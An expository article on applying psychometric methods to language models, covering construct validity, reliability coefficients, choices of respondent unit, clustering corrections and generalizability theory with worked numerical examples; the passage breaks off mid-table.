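# Psychometric validation of psychological tests given to language models

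## What psychometric validation asks of a test given to a language model

Psychometrics is the science of building and checking psychological tests. Psychologists use these tests to measure attributes they cannot observe directly, such as personality, values and intelligence, and they validate a test by collecting evidence for their interpretation of its scores. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been giving the same tests to large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, and reporting that a model is agreeable, avoids risk or can work out what another person believes. Such a result may describe the model, or it may be a measurement artefact produced by the test, the prompt or the answer format. Psychometrics has tools for telling the difference.

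A researcher might show a chatbot the statement "I am the life of the party", ask for a rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and get a 4. The researcher would then do the same with the rest of the questionnaire, add up the ratings for the statements about extraversion, and report that the model is fairly extraverted.

Decades of research support that last step when the respondent is human. People who agree with this statement tend to agree with others like it, and their friends tend to describe them as outgoing. A chatbot has no social life, but it could have a steady habit of writing in a lively, sociable way, and "extraversion" would be a fair name for that habit. The researcher would have to show that the habit exists, appears outside the questionnaire, and produced the 4.

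### From answers to a score

Extraversion is the construct in this example, the attribute that the testers want to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The words "of people" make this definition hard to apply to a language model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, with no claim about an inner psychological state. This is sensible, but a researcher who reports extraversion in this sense still has to show that there is a pattern and that "extraversion" describes it.

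Each statement in the questionnaire is an item. In the statistics, the construct is a latent variable, a quantity that is not observed directly but would explain why answers to different items are correlated. The construct is assumed to cause the answers, so that someone agrees with the party item because they are extraverted. Ye and colleagues contrast this with the usual AI benchmark, whose developers collect many problems of the kind they care about and average a model's accuracy over them. The average can rank models on the task even if nobody has defined the ability behind it.

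The link between a test item and its construct can be indirect. *Transformer based deep neural language modeling for construct specific automatic item generation*, a paper on writing test items by computer, discusses an extraversion item that contains the word "party" and points out that no single word in it explicitly describes extraverted behaviour. The item works because people who agree with it tend to be extraverted. A language model may well have learned from its training text that the item belongs on an extraversion scale, since psychologists publish their questionnaires and scoring keys, but it can know this without having the trait.

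Items also come in two directions. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item, such as "I am the life of the party," indicates more extraversion. Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I don't talk a lot," indicates less, so the tester subtracts the answer from 6 before adding it to the total. Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a ten-item scale with five items of each kind. The forward-keyed items contribute 20 points and the reverse-keyed items 10, for a total of 30, the midpoint of the possible range. If all ten items were forward-keyed, the same answers would total 40, and the model would look distinctly sociable. The tester cannot tell from either total alone that the model agreed with every item.

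### Consistent scores and what they can hide

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of test scores, splits an observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average that a respondent would get over an endless run of independent repetitions of the test. E is error, whatever pushed this particular administration above or below that average. The errors average out to zero and do not correlate with the true scores, so across a group of respondents the variances simply add: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the share of the variance that is not noise:

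reliability = var(T) / var(X)

If the true scores in a group have a variance of 8 and the errors a variance of 2, the reliability is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8, a level most users of personality scales would accept.

The name "true score" is misleading, because T contains everything consistent about a respondent's answers, whether or not it has anything to do with the construct. T is itself the sum of a part C, which comes from extraversion, and a part S, which comes from some other steady influence, such as a tendency to answer "agree" on a scale with only forward-keyed items. Suppose C has a variance of 2, S has a variance of 6, and the two are uncorrelated. The reliability is still 0.8, but extraversion accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the scores, while the tendency to agree accounts for three fifths. Calculating the reliability cannot reveal this, because the formula treats C and S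 alike.

Psychologists ran into the problem with human respondents long ago. In one reasoning test that Cronbach and Meehl discuss, scores depended strongly on a tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the item was about. They warned that high internal consistency, meaning strong agreement among a test's items, can lower validity. It counts in a test's favour only where the theory of the trait predicts it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a methodological framework for psychological research with language models, applies the same warning to models. Stable scores may reflect regularities in the training text, and the paper calls such a pattern a "measurement phantom" when researchers mistake it for a psychological phenomenon.

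A test can therefore be reliable and invalid. It is much harder for an unreliable test to be valid, because noise limits how strongly its scores can correlate with anything else, which is the reason to check reliability early. If the errors are independent of some outside measure, the correlation between the test score and that measure cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. At a reliability of 0.49, the maximum correlation is 0.7, even if the test's true scores match the outside measure perfectly.

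The formula also requires respondents who differ. A respondent is whatever unit gets one score in the analysis, which in a study of people is usually a person. A single model that always picks its most probable next word will give the same answers to the same prompt a hundred times in a row. If each run counts as a respondent, var(T) and var(X) are both zero and the ratio is undefined. The identical answers show that the software is deterministic under those settings, but they are no evidence that the questionnaire can tell an extraverted respondent from an introverted one.

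### Evidence that a score means what it should

The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), the main American guidance on testing, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. The same questionnaire can therefore be valid for one use and invalid for another. For example, an extraversion scale might work well for describing anonymous volunteers but badly for choosing among job applicants, who have a reason to present themselves as outgoing.

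The evidence comes in several kinds:

- Content evidence: the items cover the whole of the construct and little besides. Ten items about parties would leave out assertiveness.
- Convergent evidence: scores agree with other measures of the same construct, such as a differently built questionnaire or the ratings of observers.
- Discriminant evidence: scores do not go along with measures of attributes that theory keeps separate, such as vocabulary.
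- Criterion evidence: scores relate to an outcome outside the test. For a chatbot this might be how readily it starts new topics in conversation.
- Structural evidence: the items group together in the way that the theory of the construct predicts.

Cronbach and Meehl listed predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Predictive and concurrent validity both concern an outside criterion and differ in when the investigator measures it. Construct validity, which was the new idea, applies when no single criterion or set of test content is good enough to define the attribute, as is normal for personality traits. The 2014 *Standards* sort the evidence by its source: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations with other variables, and the consequences of testing. Convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence all fall under relations with other variables.

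In an invented example from the 1955 paper, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might just as well measure academic ambition. The test also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.55 with the intellectual inefficiency that painful electric shocks induce, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety state score highest on average and psychopathic patients lowest, with depressed patients and "normal" people in between. Correlations with social class, vocational aim and value orientation are negligible, which makes it hard to argue that the test measures ambition. Cronbach and Meehl would have substantial confidence that it measures proneness to anxiety, provided that the whole pattern fits the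 current theory of anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observations. Anxiety has a patchy network, but hardly anyone has written one down for a chatbot's extraversion. It is unclear whether an extraverted model should write longer replies, ask users more questions, or talk more when several models share a conversation. Unless a researcher commits to some prediction of this kind, no result can count against their claims about the trait. Cronbach and Meehl added that people who use a construct must accept substantially the same network, or evidence that convinces one of them will not convince another.

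They also wanted to estimate the degree of a test's validity rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose that theory holds creativity to be independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that plausibly calls for creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. Even with two helpful outside measures, creativity could account for anywhere between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance.

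Evidence about response processes, the steps by which a respondent gets from item to answer, deserves more attention with models than it usually gets with people. Watching people work has sometimes changed how a test is interpreted. For example, a navy aptitude test of relative movement turned out to involve both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. The process can be even harder to infer from the answer when the respondent is a model. In a 2025 study of abstract reasoning cited by Ye and colleagues, Beger and colleagues scored both the models' answers and the rules the models gave for them. Top reasoning models of that time, such as OpenAI's o3, matched human accuracy but often relied on shortcut rules that the puzzles' designers had not intended.

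None of the evidence collected on people automatically carries over to models. *From Prompts to Constructs* states the principle that changing the respondent changes what a score can mean. Ye and colleagues draw a comparison with cross-cultural psychology, where researchers have used a questionnaire from one culture in another without first checking that the concept means the same thing in both. The comparison is apt but, if anything, understates the problem, because two human cultures have far more in common than a person and a chatbot.

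### How psychological tests came to language models

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of giving tests to machines to the 1960s, when Thomas Evans described a program that solved geometric analogies from a 1940s intelligence test. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested building a single program that could take an entire standard intelligence test. By 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski were using the name "psychometric AI" for the effort to build systems that do well on all established tests of mental ability. For these researchers, a high score was the goal and showed that the engineering had worked.

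The newer work treats a model's answers as behaviour to be explained. Thilo Hagendorff named it in *Machine Psychology* (2023), which proposed studying the capabilities and behaviour of language models through behavioural tests and experiments taken from psychology. The first experiments on cognitive biases in GPT-3 were already under way when the paper appeared. Hagendorff and co-authors published an extended version in 2024. According to Ye and colleagues, it recommends generating test material procedurally, using several versions of each task, shuffling the answer options and checking unreliable outputs by hand.

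Pellert and colleagues gave language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure traits and attitudes. They assumed that models pick up something of the personalities, values and biases of the people who wrote the training text, though they stressed that they used such words metaphorically. They tested smaller open models, mostly relatives of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, partly because those models' outputs vary from run to run and partly because outsiders could not know which version they were testing.

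Pellert and colleagues tested these models with zero-shot classification instead of having them write out answers. The technique relies on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one piece of text follows from another. They presented each item separately, with its possible responses from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", and recorded the probability the model gave each response. They then combined these probabilities into scale scores using each questionnaire's usual rules. This procedure avoids random variation between runs and produces a distribution over the answers instead of the single number a chatbot would give.

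The questionnaires covered a good deal of ground:

| Questionnaire | What it covers | What Pellert and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory, 44 items | Openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | Six English-language models had similar profiles, high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism |
| Short Dark Tetrad, 28 items | Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, sadism | Mostly scores of 2 to 3 on a 5-point scale, with high narcissism for two models |
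| Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, 57 items | Basic human values | Mostly small differences between the "he" and "she" versions of the items |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Moral norms | More weight on authority, loyalty and purity than among politically moderate Americans |
| Gender/Sex Diversity Beliefs Scale | Beliefs about gender and sex | Little affirmation of gender diversity in any model |

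The six models' similar profiles in the first row could come from their shared elicitation method or from the general kind of training text they had in common, so they may not be a finding about the character of language models. The German results also give some reason for caution. Two multilingual models answered the personality questionnaire in English and German, and both scored higher on agreeableness in English. Pellert and colleagues suggested that such gaps could reflect translation problems or differences between the English and German training data.

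The researchers acknowledged that much remained untested. They had not told the models that the answer options form an ordered scale, but were somewhat reassured that the probabilities were not concentrated at both extremes at once. They said this only partly addressed consistency and called for more work on reliability and validity. They also had no evidence yet on how the measured traits relate to a model's behavior in use. They showed that giving questionnaires to language models can produce differentiated profiles, but did not establish, or claim to have established, that these profiles measure personality or values.

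### What researchers have checked and what they have skipped

The use of psychological tests on language models has spread faster than their validation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes the dominant practice as giving a model a validated human questionnaire and reporting the resulting trait estimates. One project it cites covered 18 models and more than half a million item administrations. Ye and colleagues sort the literature into eight areas: personality traits, values, morality, attitudes and opinions, heuristics and biases, social interaction, the psychology of language, and learning and other cognitive capabilities. The tests include rating scales, open-ended conversations, and simulations in which a model acts as an agent. Ye and colleagues included studies that only administer a scale and report the scores,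 but judged them to have limited scientific value.

In 2024, Löhn and colleagues drew up seven requirements for psychological tests of language models and checked a sample of 25 studies against them. In Ye and colleagues' summary, the requirements are reliability, validity, suitability of the test to what language models can do, non-disclosure of the test material, valid comparisons, sound translation and transparency. The last three are grouped under fairness. The audit found that researchers often overlooked these requirements.

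Published human questionnaires have the most trouble meeting the requirement of non-disclosure, because a model may reproduce a familiar pattern of answers if the items were in its training text. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen on a similar problem, that of pupils coached for a test. The test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves their schoolwork along with their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. The same comparison would work for a model that has seen a test in training, but it requires a measure of behaviour outside the test, which researchers often do not have.

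*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examines tests of sexism, racism and morality, notes that few studies evaluate reliability and validity together. It describes an earlier check, from 2023, in which researchers gave an anxiety questionnaire to 12 models in alternate forms and with the answer options in random order. They found acceptable reliability for only six of the models, so the other six models' scores can't be taken at face value. It is still unclear whether the scores of the six that passed have anything to do with anxiety.

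Other gaps depend on the type of test. Ye and colleagues report that validation has become more common for personality questionnaires but lags behind for ability tests. Researchers rarely examine whether results on structured ability tests generalise to real interactions between people and models. The newer simulations are closer to real use but were often developed without rigorous psychometric methods, so they may miss part of the construct or measure something irrelevant to it.

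Researchers who worry that models have memorised the established questionnaires rewrite the items or have a language model generate new ones. This makes content validity a particular concern, because the new items may cover the construct badly. Ye and colleagues find that researchers rarely check for this.

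## Who counts as a respondent

Psychologists usually validate a questionnaire using a table with one row per person and one column per item. Two items correlate if the people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Cronbach's alpha, a reliability coefficient, depends on how strongly all the items of a scale vary together, and factor analysis is used to find groups of items that vary together. These calculations only work if the rows differ.

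When language models take a psychological test, each respondent, or row in the data, could be a whole model, a character that the model plays, or one run of the model. This choice determines where the differences between rows come from, and therefore what a reliability coefficient or a correlation describes.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tried to run a factor analysis on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Even with the randomness of the output turned up, the models gave the same answer to most items every time. To get enough variation, the researchers had to change the prompt, either by adding a description of a fictional person or by fixing the answer to the first item and letting the model answer the rest.

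### Each model as one individual

The simplest design counts each model as one respondent. Answers then vary because of differences between the models, such as size, training text and fine-tuning. This design can test whether models differ in their default answers and whether those differences correlate with anything else. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* uses it for 17 models, averaging five runs of each. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) use it for 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, and argue that a model's default behaviour is the most relevant to its actual use.

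These samples are very small by the standards of personality research, although Zierahn and colleagues have assembled a panel of 244 models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* estimates that a study would need about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. Panels also usually consist of popular, accessible models, so they aren't random samples of any wider group. The 17-model study leaves out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis for this kind of reason. Its authors consider it unclear which differences between models should count as individual differences. The 25-model study does include a factor analysis, and the results fairly describe those 25 models, but it is harder to say what wider group they describe.

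Another problem is restriction of range, which means that the respondents are too similar to reveal how well a test works. Companies train their chatbots to be helpful and polite in much the same way, so the models' true scores may lie close together. The scale described earlier had a true-score variance of 8, an error variance of 2 and a reliability of 0.8. If the true-score variance falls to 2 and the errors stay the same, the reliability drops to 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. Correlations shrink too. If two measures correlate 0.60 in a broad group, they would correlate about 0.35 in a group where one of them has half the standard deviation, assuming a straight-line relationship with the same scatter around it. A weak correlation across a panel of similar chatbots may therefore reflect their similarity more than a flaw in the test, but the test would still be of little use for choosing between them.

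### One model playing many people

In the second design, the researcher tells one model to answer as many different people. One of the personas used by Sühr and colleagues is a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga every day. Each persona gets a row in the data, and the variation between rows comes from the descriptions in the prompt. This design tests how well a model simulates different people. A model that gives consistently shy answers when playing a shy accountant has followed the description, which may be a useful ability. A good actor could do the same for 100 characters, and the resulting table wouldn't show how extraverted the actor is.

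The researcher also controls how widely the personas vary. With a mixture of very shy and very outgoing personas, the true-score variance in the example might rise from 8 to 32, and the reliability would rise to 32/34, or 0.94, even though the questionnaire was no better than before.

A better check is to compare the simulated people with real ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) does this for 37 models, using a set of Lithuanian organisational-psychology questionnaires. The models generally got the direction of relationships between attributes right, but their simulated respondents varied too little and were too coherent. The best model scored 0.81 on a composite measure of psychometric structure. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces the distributions and correlations in existing data without using a language model, scored 0.82 when fitted to other respondents. The real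 answers of the same people scored 0.89. Real people are somewhat inconsistent, so an unusually high Cronbach's alpha in a simulated sample can indicate a poor simulation.

The difference between these two designs explains part of why published results seem to conflict. Serapio-García and colleagues, who used personas to generate 1,250 response profiles per model, reported high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models. The 17-model study used default answers and found that test scores did not match behaviour. Both results could be right, because a model can keep well to a described character even if its default answers predict little about what it does. But the design difference can't be the whole explanation, because Sühr and colleagues took their personas from the same project as Serapio-García and colleagues and still could not recover the human five-factor structure. They suggested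 that Serapio-García and colleagues' longer questionnaire or different models might explain the difference in results.

### Repeated runs of one model

The third design gives each run of a single model its own row. If the prompt stays the same, the variation comes from random sampling. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one of them. The temperature setting controls how random this draw is. Lower temperatures favour the most likely words or fragments, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one, which removes the sampling variation.

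Repeated runs can show how stable one model's answers are, but not how models differ. Many researchers also ask each item in a fresh conversation, so only the run label connects the answers within a run. Across runs, the items should then be uncorrelated and Cronbach's alpha should be close to zero, even if the model tends to answer in a very consistent way.

Setting the temperature to zero makes results easier to reproduce, but it can distort comparisons between models. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, model A answers an item with 4 in 55% of runs and 2 in the rest, while model B answers 4 in 95% of runs and 2 in the rest. A averages 3.1 and B averages 3.9, but at zero both always answer 4, so the difference disappears. Model C, which answers 4 in 45% of runs and 2 in the rest, averages 2.9, close to A. At zero it always answers 2, which widens its gap with A from 0.2 points to 2.

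Even at temperature zero, a model's output isn't always identical. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one model. The differences came from how the servers grouped requests, so they hardly reflect anything psychological.

### Why 750 runs are not 750 respondents

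Some studies combine several models with many runs of each. In the 25-model study, every model answered every item 30 times, which gives a table of 750 rows. Treating these as 750 separate respondents would greatly overstate the precision of the results, because a second run of the same model adds little to the first. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures how much precision they lose:

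design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

Here n is the number of runs per model. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance between models rather than between runs of the same model. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent respondents that would estimate an average equally precisely.

With an ICC of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.9, or 27.1. The effective sample size of the 750 rows is then 750/27.1, or about 28 independent respondents. Standard errors that ignore the clustering are too small by a factor of √27.1, or about 5.2.

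| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 750 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 192 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 28 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 |

Adding more runs per model barely increases the effective sample size. It can't exceed the number of models divided by the ICC, a limit of 27.8 in this example.

Kish's formula is for averages, but correlations lose precision in much the same way when scores hardly change between runs. If extraversion scores correlated 0.30 with the length of models' replies, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.23 to 0.36 with 750 independent respondents. With 25, it would run from −0.11 to 0.62, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

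The 25-model study handled this by weighting the runs. It split each model's runs into two halves of 15 and gave each run a weight of 1/15, so that every model counted once in each half and the total weight was 25. When all models have the same number of runs, this leaves the averages and correlations unchanged but corrects the sample size used to judge their precision. When some models have more runs than others, giving each model a total weight of one also stops the heavily sampled ones from dominating. Another option is to average each model's runs before the analysis, which also reduces the noise. The study tried this too and got nearly identical factors.

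Answers can also cluster by question. Didenko and colleagues ran most of their 20 models on 225 scenarios, 30 times each, at temperature zero. Grouping the runs by scenario, they found a median ICC of 0.985, so a typical model's thousands of answers were equivalent to only about 227 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also reports that when models rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and prompt.

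Even a low ICC matters when the clusters are large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, analyses 8,830 responses to 350 recurring prompts. The ICC by prompt was only 0.171, but this reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716. The authors disclosed that their confidence intervals were therefore roughly 2.3 times too narrow, although the main effects kept the same direction when they reanalysed the data to allow for the clustering.

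Weighting does not make the models independent. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so 25 models may count as considerably fewer than 25 independent respondents. In an extreme case, Didenko and colleagues found that YandexGPT and Alice AI LLM made identical choices on all 214 scenarios that both answered, so their panel of 20 named models effectively contained 19. A useful check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out each developer's models in turn. In the 25-model study, most of the factor structure remained similar, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, on an index where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

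### Building an artificial population

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, used dropout to get many respondents from one model without writing personas. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's neurons. They created 50 variants of each of nine small models from the BERT, GPT and RoBERTa families, with a dropout rate of 10%. Each variant kept the same neurons switched off throughout, so it could answer every question as a consistent respondent.

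Their first experiment tested typicality: people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a sparrow rather than a penguin as an example of a bird. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the category name after a prompt containing the item, and correlated this with human typicality rankings. The effect appeared in nearly every category, but the overall correlations were weaker in the populations than in the original single models.

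The second experiment tested structural priming, the tendency to reuse the grammatical structure of a recent sentence. An earlier study had reported this effect in language models. Roberts and colleagues compared the probability of a sentence on its own, after a sentence with the same structure, and after one with the same meaning but a different structure. Only the GPT-2 and RoBERTa models assigned the target sentence a higher probability after one with the same structure, and the differently structured sentence had an average effect about 96% as large. Most of the apparent priming therefore came from putting any related sentence before the target. RoBERTa showed at most a marginal priming effect.

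Roberts and colleagues concluded that single models tend to overstate cognitive effects. The typicality result directly supports this. The priming result is harder to attribute to the use of a population, because the researchers also added a control for the effect of any preceding sentence, and that control could have exposed the problem in a single model. The 50 variants share nearly all their parameters, so they are much less independent than 50 people. They are best treated as a test of whether an effect survives small disruptions to the network, and Roberts and colleagues did not claim that they resemble a human sample. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial chatbots.

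### Individual or population?

Researchers have not settled whether a language model is more like a person or a group of people. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary somewhat, or whether its distribution of possible answers is a population and each response is a sample of one member. If it is a population, its average score may describe none of its members. Didenko and colleagues had earlier found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat chose individualist options in some scenarios and collectivist ones in others, so an average would make them look moderate.

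In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) argues that a model is better seen as a simulator of many perspectives than as a single machine mind. When a model completes "Mao Zedong was...", Lin takes the answer to be a likely continuation, not an opinion. Lin expects a model trained only on traditional Chinese text to be more negative about Mao than one trained only on simplified Chinese text, unless later training pushes them towards neutrality. This is a good argument against treating the answer as a belief, but a study of default answers needs only a reliable difference in how two models complete the sentence.

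There is now fairly strong evidence that such differences exist. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how emotionally arousing or how concrete a word is, with five repetitions. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its deviations on particular words. These word-specific deviations accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, far more than chance would produce. A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from those of other models.

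The researchers needed repeated ratings of each word to tell a lasting peculiarity from noise. The study covers only ten models and does not establish whether the peculiarities persist in richer contexts or predict behaviour. An obvious next test would use persona prompts. If one model's vegan and accountant personas shared peculiarities that the same personas lacked in another model, it would make sense to treat the model as an individual even while it was playing other people.

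## Reliability across items, occasions and prompts

Researchers can't observe a true score directly, so they assess reliability by comparing measurements that should agree: answers to different items on one scale, scores on the same test at two different times, or scores from the same items in differently worded prompts. Ye and colleagues call the findings on language models mixed. The findings depend partly on the type of reliability, so a test can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

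### Agreement between items

Cronbach's alpha compares the items with each other. For a scale of k items, it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items have nothing in common, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If respondents who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the total varies more than that, and alpha rises towards 1. When all the items have the same variance, the formula simplifies to its standardised form, where r is the mean correlation between items:

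α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If 10 items have a mean correlation of 0.3 with each other, alpha is 3/3.7, or 0.81. With 60 items it is 18/18.7, or 0.96. The items in the longer scale are no better, but their errors cancel out more fully because there are more of them. Even a mean correlation of 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.87 with 60 items. A high alpha on a long questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the individual items are good.

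Alpha also doesn't show that the items measure a single construct. Suppose five of ten items measure extraversion and the other five measure tidiness, with a correlation of 0.6 between items of the same kind and 0 between items of different kinds. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are of the same kind, so the mean correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.78, even though the total score mixes two unrelated things. A response bias that pushes every answer in the same direction can also inflate alpha.

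McDonald's omega starts from a factor model, which estimates how strongly each item depends on the construct. That strength is the item's loading. If the items are standardised to a variance of 1, the part of an item's variance that the construct does not explain is 1 minus the squared loading, and this is the item's unique variance. Omega is

ω = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of unique variances)

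Alpha is based on the assumption that all items are equally good indicators of the construct. If they aren't, and their errors are independent, alpha underestimates reliability. For example, four items with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 have a total loading of 2.4, or 5.76 squared, and their unique variances add up to 2.30. Omega is 5.76/(5.76 + 2.30), or 0.71, while alpha is 0.67.

That gain is modest. A variant called omega hierarchical helps more, because it counts only variance from a factor common to all the items. It would be zero for the mixture of extraversion and tidiness. Every version of omega depends on a factor model that fits the data, so a researcher has to check the fit first.

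### The same test at another time

Test–retest reliability is the correlation between respondents' scores on two occasions. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives a human benchmark of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used 60-item questionnaire. People's moods change in that time, and their personalities change slightly.

The sources of change are different for a language model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists random sampling, tiny numerical differences in the computation, and unannounced updates by the provider. Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, and the other two usually matter little over a short interval. If a researcher tests 20 models at temperature zero on Monday and again on Tuesday, nearly all the answers will be the same, and the correlation between the two days'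 scores will be close to 1. The correlation would also be close to 1 for a questionnaire of nonsense sentences, as long as the models differed in how they answered them.

The numerical differences that remain at temperature zero can have large effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero.

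At higher temperatures, an immediate retest mostly measures sampling noise. For this reason, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which builds simulated respondents with fixed underlying trait values, avoids the term "test–retest". It drew answers from the same simulated respondents twice and found average correlations of 0.63 to 0.69 between the two draws. These are close to the published retest correlations for short human questionnaires, but the paper warns that the two are not the same quantity, because nothing about the simulated respondents had changed between draws. The correlations also depend on the temperature, so a researcher could raise them by lowering it.

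In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) tested seven models twice, five days apart. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The researchers asked each one to pretend to be human and gave it six instruments with 21 scales, covering personality, self-consciousness, impression management and political orientation. They measured agreement between the two occasions with an intraclass correlation and weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

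Intraclass correlations indicated at least fair agreement on 17 scales for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for GPT-3.5, but on only six for GPT-4 and five for Gemini. GPT-4's two sets of answers agreed less than chance would predict on seven scales. Bodroža and colleagues concluded that the models' stability over time was limited and varied by model and instrument.

Each coefficient was calculated across the items of a scale for one model, so it measures whether the model answered each item in the same way on both days, not whether the scale can tell one model from another. A model's average score can be similar on both days even when the coefficient is low. On the conscientiousness items of the Big Five Inventory-2, GPT-4 had a kappa of −0.20, yet its average score was 3.67 on both occasions. GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0 for altruism, although its averages of 4.5 and 5 were both very high. It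 gave every altruism item the top answer on one of the two days, which left no differences between items for the other day's answers to match.

The five-day gap between tests probably caused little of the instability. Bodroža and colleagues report that no model was updated in between, and they used default settings, under which answers vary from run to run. The answers might well have been just as unstable if the second test had come five minutes later.

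A later study, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), found much more stability over a longer gap. The researchers retested 41 models after eight months, at a temperature of 1 both times. They used two 24-item scales of how models describe themselves, with items taken from existing human questionnaires. Across models, scores on the same items correlated 0.93 between the two sessions, and the researchers attributed nearly all the remaining disagreement to noise in single answers. This is compatible with the earlier study because averaging 24 answers removes much of the noise that an item-by-item comparison picks up, and a correlation across models requires only that the models keep their order and relative spacing.

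Plisiecki and colleagues also wrote two more versions of each scale, one that paraphrased the original items and one with new items on the same themes. This tests parallel-forms reliability, the agreement between different versions of one test. Scores on the same scale correlated 0.84 across versions, so rewording or replacing the items changed the scores more than retesting after eight months did.

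### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, accounts for several sources of error at once. Suppose several models answer the same items under several prompts. Some models will score higher overall, which is the difference the researcher wants to measure. Every model will agree more with some items than with others, and some prompts will raise every model's score.

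The interactions lower reliability. In a model × prompt interaction, a change of wording raises one model's score and lowers another's. In a model × item interaction, a model's answer to a particular item is higher or lower than its usual level would predict. The residual is the remaining variation, including random variation between runs.

For ranking models, the differences between items and between prompts don't matter, because they affect every model alike. The interactions do matter, but they shrink as the researcher averages over more prompts and items. With V for variance, p for the number of prompts and i for the number of items, the generalizability coefficient is

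G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × prompt)/p + V(model × item)/i + V(residual)/(p × i)]

In an invented example, the variances are 0.10 for model, 0.20 for model × prompt, 0.30 for model × item and 0.60 for the residual. With one prompt and 10 items, the generalizability coefficient G is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.06), or 0.26. With 10 prompts and the same 10 items, G is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.006), or 0.64.

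| Prompts | Items | Answers per model | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.32 |
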